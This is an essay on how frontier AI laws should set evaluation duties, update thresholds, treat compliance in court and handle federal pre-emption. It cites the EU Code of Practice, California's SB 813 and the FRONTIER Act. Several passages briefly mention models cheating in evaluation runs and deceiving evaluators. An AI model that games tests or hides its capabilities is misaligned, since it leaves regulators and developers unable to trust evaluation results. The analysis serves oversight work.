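The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it names no benchmark. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. "Standardised" and "state of the art" are in tension, because a protocol becomes standard only after many people have agreed on it, and by then it may be out of date. SWE-bench Pro, for example, lost its main corporate sponsor within a year of being recommended.

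The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) favours state-of-the-art evaluation over prescribed methods. It gives examples of methods, from sets of questions to studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and lets signatories choose. Every signatory must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's appendix on elicitation requires developers to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and to match their methods to the abilities of likely attackers. They might do this with better tools and prompts, more computing time for each task, or extra training. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

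Suppose one law had named SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and another had used the European wording. In March 2026 the first law would still have required every developer to run the test, though its publisher had abandoned it. Under the second, a developer that relied only on that test would have struggled to call its evaluation state of the art, and no legislature would have had to act. But the European duty stays current only if officials notice such changes, and a developer can defend an odd choice of test for months before anyone rules against it.

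### What a law can fix

A lawmaker who leaves the test open can still fix a good deal around it.

| Part of the duty | Possible fixed rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| That an evaluation takes place | Evaluate every covered model | Whether the evaluation was good enough |
| Timing | Finish before release and before wide use inside the company | Extra tests during training |
| Subjects | A minimum list of dangers | Other dangers the developer finds |
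| Disclosure | Method, settings, scoring and all results | What the results mean |
| Repetition | Repeat after listed changes, and at least every six months | Whether a smaller change matters |

The Code requires signatories to complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and to run lighter tests along the way at trigger points, which may depend on elapsed time, training compute or who has access. But each signatory chooses its own trigger points and only has to describe and justify them, and the Code doesn't tie the full assessment to the start of internal use. A statute could add fixed deadlines for both the lighter tests and the full assessment.

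The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must then look for others. The list should remain useful longer than any benchmark, because cyberattacks will still be a risk when every current test of hacking ability is obsolete.

Disclosure is the most useful requirement to make a fixed rule, because it lets a regulator see the weaknesses of scores. Signatories must report all relevant results to the AI Office, describe how they elicited and scored each test, and compare results across versions of the model and across settings. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its harnesses, and METR gave all three time horizons instead of choosing one. Adopting these practices would improve the rule. A law could require developers to report results both in the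 set-up common to all companies and in the strongest one they know, with cheating runs counted each way. An inspector could check that the numbers are there without deciding which is right.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring samples is a good idea, but the minimum is low. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a cheating run (1 − 0.9⁵), and it would take 29 samples to reach 95%. The AI Office can ask for more, but that fixes the problem only if someone there thinks to ask.

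Further training should require a new evaluation. So should new tools, better memory and more computing time per task, whenever the developer offers them to customers or its own staff, because Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled with no change to the model. Repeating evaluations at a fixed interval also catches improvements that outsiders make with their own software.

### The case for naming tests

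Letting developers choose their own evaluation methods has a drawback that is easy to overlook when benchmarks fail. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that where a law sets no standard, companies set their own, and courts and regulators later judge them by it because no other exists. It proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can assess a company against "something other than the provider’s own choices". The EU relied on standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems, and they missed their August 2025 deadline.

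Two of the article's examples show why published standards matter. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. There was no published standard for an acceptable error rate that could have forced an earlier correction. In the United States, guidelines from 1978 define how to measure whether a hiring test disadvantages a group and how large a gap counts as a problem. They gave employers and agencies a common measure, but they were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind, and nobody has written the equivalent for hiring by AI. The second example supports both sides, since the common measure was valuable but went out of date.

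These cases concern hiring and public benefits, where an agency can count wrong decisions. No such count exists for frontier AI, and the Code already gives the AI Office more to work with than those regulators had. But the charge that developers choose methods that favor them still applies. The Astra results show how much the choice of set-up alone can change a score, and OpenAI published its findings about ARC-AGI-3 when those findings raised its own model's score.

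A named test would also let a regulator rank models on one scale, and companies would know in advance what to run. The arguments for named tests are good reasons to make every developer report results from the same few tests in the same set-up. They are much weaker reasons for a pass mark, because the reporting rule alone would let regulators compare models and stop companies from choosing flattering tests.

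### Secret tests and replacements

A regulator or a public institute could go further and write the common tests itself, keep the questions secret and change them often. Secrecy guards against leaked answers, and FrontierMath offers a way to check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has seen and problems it has not. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A model that had benefited from the answers would do better on the problems OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on the easier tiers, by 52% to 42%, but Epoch does not regard either gap as statistically significant. With so few questions, the check would catch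 only blatant cheating.

Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot find faults in questions they cannot read. FrontierMath had been in use for well over a year before Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in May 2026, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Each test also makes the questions less secret, because they usually pass through the developer's own computers. The Code bars signatories from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. A law should make the same ban a fixed rule and require developers to delete the questions after testing. An inspector could check the deletion only from the developer's logs, so it is safest to assume that each question can be used only a limited number of times.

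Secrecy does not prevent saturation either, because only new questions can do that. When METR enlarged its suite in January and moved it to Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, its estimates of models' time horizons shifted, so it recalculated them for 14 earlier models. A regulator that replaces a test should likewise run some older models on the new one, or it will not know whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder test. The tests should be named in a notice that the institute can reissue within weeks. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted that part of the Code suggest reviewing it every two years or so. That interval is sensible for its general duties but too long for a list of tests, since it is ten months longer than Tier 4 lasted.

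Developers might object to being tested on questions they can never inspect. This objection would be serious if a bad score led to a fine, but weaker if it only led to a closer look. The institute could largely address it by publishing each set of questions after retiring it, which would also let outsiders find errors before the institute repeats them in the next set. Questions about making weapons would still have to stay secret.

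## How fixed values are updated, and how they affect the general duty

Most numbers in a frontier AI law will eventually need changing. The procedure for changing a number determines who chooses the new one and how long the outdated one stays in force (*U* in the durability formula).

| Procedure | Who controls it | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory amendment | Legislature | 17½ months for California's SB 813; about 8 for the EU's new high-risk dates |
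| EU delegated act | European Commission; Parliament or member states can block it | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months for objections |
| Agency rule | Agency | FRONTIER Act thresholds: public comment, then at least 180 days |
| Emergency agency rule | Agency | Under a week from announcement for the 2023 chip controls |
| Mandatory review | A reviewer, who may only recommend | Yearly in California, plus the time to legislate |
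| Expiry date | Nobody has to act | Three years for one proposed limit on state laws |
| Formula | Nobody, once the law sets it | Yearly for American merger thresholds |
| Variation for one firm | Regulator, on the firm's request | Depends on the case |

### Amending the statute

California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditors, moved at an ordinary pace. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it on 21 February 2025 and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. The bill originally concerned occupational therapists' patient records, and McNerney replaced that text with the AI version on 26 March 2025. The AI version then took 17½ months, although it passed its final votes by 39 to 0 and 67 to 6. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, which adds a few more months.

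A looming deadline can speed up amendments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the standards bodies had not finished their work. The change was law by July 2026, days before the rules would have started to apply. New York rewrote its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed the first version. Both amendments helped companies. The EU gave them more time, and New York cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Two cases don't prove much, but companies facing a deadline usually lobby harder for relief than anyone lobbies for a stricter value.

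### Delegated acts and agency rules

Legislators can avoid this by letting another body change the number. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a regulation the Commission adopts under powers in the original law. The Commission consults experts from the member states, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

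In principle, the Commission could change the threshold in well under a year. But by April 2026, 20 months after the Act entered into force, it had not committed to an update, although several governments had asked for one. The Commission may have wanted better evidence before choosing a figure, and it can deal with individual models by accepting a rebuttal for a model above the threshold or designating one below it. Still, its power to update the threshold does not require it to decide by a given date.

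The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan released, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish each decision with its reasons. Any change would go through public comment and take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. Suppose reviews are two years apart, a threshold goes out of date midway between them, and the Under Secretary waits for the next review. If the rulemaking then takes nine months (an assumed figure), the old threshold stays in force for another 27 months: 12 until the review, 9 for the rulemaking and 6 before the change takes effect. If each threshold stays suitable for 18 months, it is out of date for 27/45, or 60%, of the time. Starting the rulemaking as soon as the threshold goes out of date would cut this to 15/33, or 45%.

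The bigger flaw is that the Under Secretary may only increase the thresholds. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary should take account of gains in efficiency. But those gains allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The Under Secretary could exempt ordinary models that had come to exceed the thresholds, but could not lower the thresholds to cover dangerous models that fell below them.

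American agencies can act much faster in an emergency. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by selling slightly modified chips there, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In October 2023 the department banned the modified chips too, with a rule that took effect within a week of its announcement, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. It used an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into force before taking comments. Companies can challenge such shortcuts in court, and the second rule still came a year after the first.

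A power to update a compute threshold should include a power to replace compute with another measure, because changing the number may not be enough. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000, nearly doubling it each year on average. But by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, so no limit on the speed of a single computer would have worked. The government kept the measure until 2006.

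### Reviews, expiry dates and formulas

California must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but only the legislature can adopt the resulting recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acted on them at its normal speed, it would pass a bill in autumn 2027 that took effect in January 2028. A problem that emerged just after the first review would have to wait for the second and might not be fixed until January 2029, two years later. New York's new office could move faster because it can make rules itself.

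Winter and Bullock observe that American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality, though reviews work better in some other countries. Their later essay, *Radical Optionality*, recommends definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

A governor can also order a review. Nine days after signing SB 813, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the law's deadlines from January 2028 to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on extending incident reports to cover loss of control, a gap exposed by the attack on Hugging Face. Newsom could tell state agencies to finish early because the law sets only a latest date, but he could not have changed the definition of an incident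 by executive order.

An expiry date forces a decision, since the rule lapses if nobody renews it. Whether that is wise depends on what happens after it lapses. Under the FRONTIER Act, provisional emergency orders against dangerous models would lapse after 45 days and final ones after 90, and the government could renew a final order only with a new finding of risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is sensible, because an order that nobody can justify any longer should end. An expiry date on an incident deadline would be a mistake, because a distracted legislature could let the deadline lapse by accident.

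Formulas work best for updating dollar thresholds. Every year since 2005, the US Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the size at which companies must report a planned merger, in line with national output. The basic figure rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a vote in Congress. The same method would work for the $500 million revenue threshold in state AI laws. It would work less well for compute thresholds because no official statistic tracks how much compute a given capability needs, so whoever estimated it would effectively be setting the threshold.

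### Changing a value for one company

British nuclear and radiation regulators can approve a different value for a single site or worker. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by letting a developer delete some agent logs early if they contain sensitive personal data. This is quicker than changing the rule and keeps one awkward case from undermining it.

But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an exception for one relaxes the rule for a large part of the industry. Rivals will ask for the same treatment, and officials may find it easier to refuse a small company than a large one. The regulator should publish each exception and its reasons, give it an end date, and require the developer to show that it meets the purpose of the rule in another way. Some values should allow no exceptions, such as the deadline for telling the authorities that people are in immediate danger,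 because no developer needs extra time to do that.

### Keeping updates from weakening the rule

A power to update a rule can fail by weakening it or by never being used. The export controls went through both stages, as the government kept raising the figure and then left a useless measure in place for years. Several features would reduce these risks:

- The power should let the regulator tighten a value as well as loosen it.
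- Tightening could take effect quickly, with public comments afterwards, while loosening should always wait for comments and published reasons.
- If the regulator misses a review date, an independent panel's recommendation should take effect until the regulator decides otherwise.

Companies could fairly object that a value might be tightened suddenly when they are halfway through a training run. That matters little if the rule only requires a notice, since the developer just fills in a form. A more demanding rule could apply only to training runs that start after the change. The panel would need staff and a source of advice outside the industry, but leaving an important number wrong for years would be worse.

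### How a minimum comes to be treated as enough

Fixed rules can also weaken the general duty even when their numbers are still right. Company staff tend to concentrate on what inspectors check. If the compliance team reports each month on 50 deadlines and records, and nobody reports on whether the model is safe enough, managers will focus on the deadlines. Lord Cullen made a similar complaint about the old offshore rules. Regulators face the same pressure, because a missed deadline is easier to prove than a poor safety decision.

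The more fixed rules a regulator has to check, the less time it has to judge conduct under the general duty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator's ten inspectors work a total of 16,000 hours a year and supervise five developers, and that checking one fixed rule at one developer takes eight hours. With 40 fixed rules, the checks take 1,600 hours, or 10% of the total, which leaves 2,880 hours per developer for the general duty. With 300 rules, they take 12,000 hours, or 75%, which leaves 800 hours per developer.

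Defenders of fixed rules can answer that good ones save inspectors time elsewhere. An inspector who can read a signed release decision and a complete set of test results will judge the release faster than one who has to reconstruct them from interviews. This is true of rules about records and access, but less so of detailed rules about how to run a test, which add checks without giving the inspector much information about the result. The regulator can also protect time for the general duty by committing to a full review of each developer's safety decisions every year, however many routine checks are outstanding.

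### Compliance as a defence in court

Under American negligence law, a company generally can't defeat a lawsuit just by showing that it obeyed every rule. A court can treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but still find the company negligent if a careful company would have done more. A legislature can make compliance a complete defense, but that turns the minimum into a maximum, because a developer then gains no legal protection by doing more than the rules require.

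Under British workplace safety law, an employer that follows an approved code of practice has done enough on the specific matters the code covers. This gives companies certainty on those matters, but the general duty still applies to everything else, so following a rule on ladders does not excuse a dangerous machine. An employer can also use another method, but if it is prosecuted, it has to show that its method complied with the law.

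The simplest protection is a sentence in the statute such as "Compliance with the fixed requirements of this Act is not, by itself, compliance with the general duty." The law should also penalize breaches of the duty even when the fixed requirements are met, or this statement will have little effect. Stating the purpose of the rules helps too, though Winter and Bullock admit that there is little empirical evidence on how well purpose clauses work.

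All of this depends on the law having a general duty. The state AI laws mostly require developers to write a safety framework and follow it, so a clause protecting such a duty would have little effect. Ordinary negligence law is the main reason developers under those laws would have to do more than the minimum, so it is important that legislators don't make compliance with the statutes a defence to negligence claims.

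### The effect of signing the EU Code of Practice

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until European standards bodies publish formal standards. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had breached its duty to mitigate systemic risks. A formal standard would give more protection, because under the Act a developer that meets one is presumed to have complied with the duties the standard covers.

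However, the Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that for signatories it would focus on checking whether they follow the Code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply through other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. Signing is therefore a good way to reduce scrutiny, and in practice the Code is likely to become most of what the Commission checks.

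This does limited harm while the Code consists mainly of general duties, since checking that a signatory used state-of-the-art evaluations still takes judgement. The risk is greater where the Code sets a number. A signatory that submits the minimum of five random samples from an evaluation has complied, and an official checking adherence has no particular reason to ask for more, even though five samples can easily miss occasional cheating by the model. The AI Office should routinely ask for more samples.

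### California's SB 813

The successive versions of SB 813, listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), began by making compliance a defence and ended by rejecting the idea. The first AI version would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have escaped liability by proving that the model was certified, which is known as an affirmative defence. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", with an exception for intentional misconduct. A developer that knew of a flaw the certifier had missed could have left it unfixed and still had a defence unless the victim proved intent.

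In May 2025 McNerney replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. The presumption would have added little protection, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove a lack of care anyway. Its main benefit to the developer would have been a favourable jury instruction.

Under the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a company, because a report warning of a weakness that the developer ignored would be strong evidence for the victim. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least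 ten years, so that evidence should still exist when a case reaches court.

The final clause matters more because amendments on 24 August 2026, 16 days before the governor signed the bill, dropped the state's duty to write minimum and advanced standards. An earlier version let auditors use an "advanced safety standard" as well as check compliance with state law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the amendments. The audits now examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which for a frontier developer mainly means writing, publishing and following its own framework. A clean audit would therefore show that the developer had complied with the law, but not much about whether its model was safe. If the original defence had survived alongside these narrower audits, a developer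 could have obtained near-immunity by following a framework it wrote itself.

### Federal minimums and maximums

The same problem arises between federal and state governments. A federal minimum lets states set stricter rules, but a federal maximum prevents this, even if the federal rule later proves too weak. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law pre-emption.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. As a minimum standard, this would override California's 15-day deadline but still let a state require reports within 24 hours. As a maximum standard, it would invalidate the 24-hour rule too. If 72 hours proved too slow, states could shorten the deadline only under the minimum standard.

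Two Supreme Court cases show how much depends on a statute's wording. In 2008 the Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state lawsuit over its safety, because the statute on medical devices bars state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection keep her award from the manufacturer, although federal officials had approved the drug's warning label. The statute on drugs had no such clause, so the Court treated the approved label as a minimum.

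The main federal AI proposals differ in the same way:

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | State rules that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on how people deploy and use AI; civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New duties on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protection of minors; state purchasing rules |
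| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Rules weaker than the federal ones | More protective rules |
| Anthropic's draft | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Laws on other subjects |

The Great American AI Act was the discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act. Sources disagree about whether it would have overridden the three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner said it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said its wording could reach all three. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a question-and-answer document from Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized". Because that document came from the sponsor, it is the better guide to what the draft was meant to do, and it fits DLA Piper's reading. Sacha Haworth of the Tech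 Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The draft's limit on state laws would have expired after three years. That is better than a permanent ban, because the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. But three years is long compared with the life of many AI rules. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." It is two and a half times as long as the best model took to saturate the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

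The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have set a maximum in its three subjects, so states could not have imposed stricter rules. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the text's ban on "new substantive obligations" might seem to spare laws already in force. State attorneys general could still have chosen to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. General law, presumably including negligence, would also have survived.

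The ban, combined with the power to raise thresholds, would have made mistakes hard to correct. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, a developer training at 5 × 10²⁶ would leave the federal regime. The states could not require it to report incidents or undergo audits, because those subjects would be reserved for Congress. The Under Secretary would have no power to lower the threshold again.

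Trahan's November outline would largely solve this by turning the ban into a minimum, although its full text was still unpublished at the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast. Anthropic's draft looks closer to a maximum in the areas it covers. Baker Botts says the draft would override some state laws, and the firm doesn't mention an exception for stricter ones.

The case for a maximum is that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small businesses. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws,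 so it is weak evidence about rules for a few very large developers. For those companies, filing similar reports with several states is a nuisance but not a serious cost, and a shared federal form could remove most of the duplicate work without stopping states from asking for more.

A minimum needs careful drafting too, because a state law can be stricter than the federal rule in some respects and looser in others. Fiefia's own bill, which died in the Utah Senate this year, is a good test case. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, a right for whistleblowers to sue, and a child protection plan for large chatbots. A judge who compared the whole bill with the FRONTIER Act might find it either stricter or looser. Comparing each requirement separately would be easier, since 15 days is plainly weaker than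 72 hours and the other provisions could stand. Federal medical privacy rules already work this way. They let a state provision survive if it is "more stringent" and list what that means. Congress could do the same for AI and state that the shorter of two deadlines is more protective.
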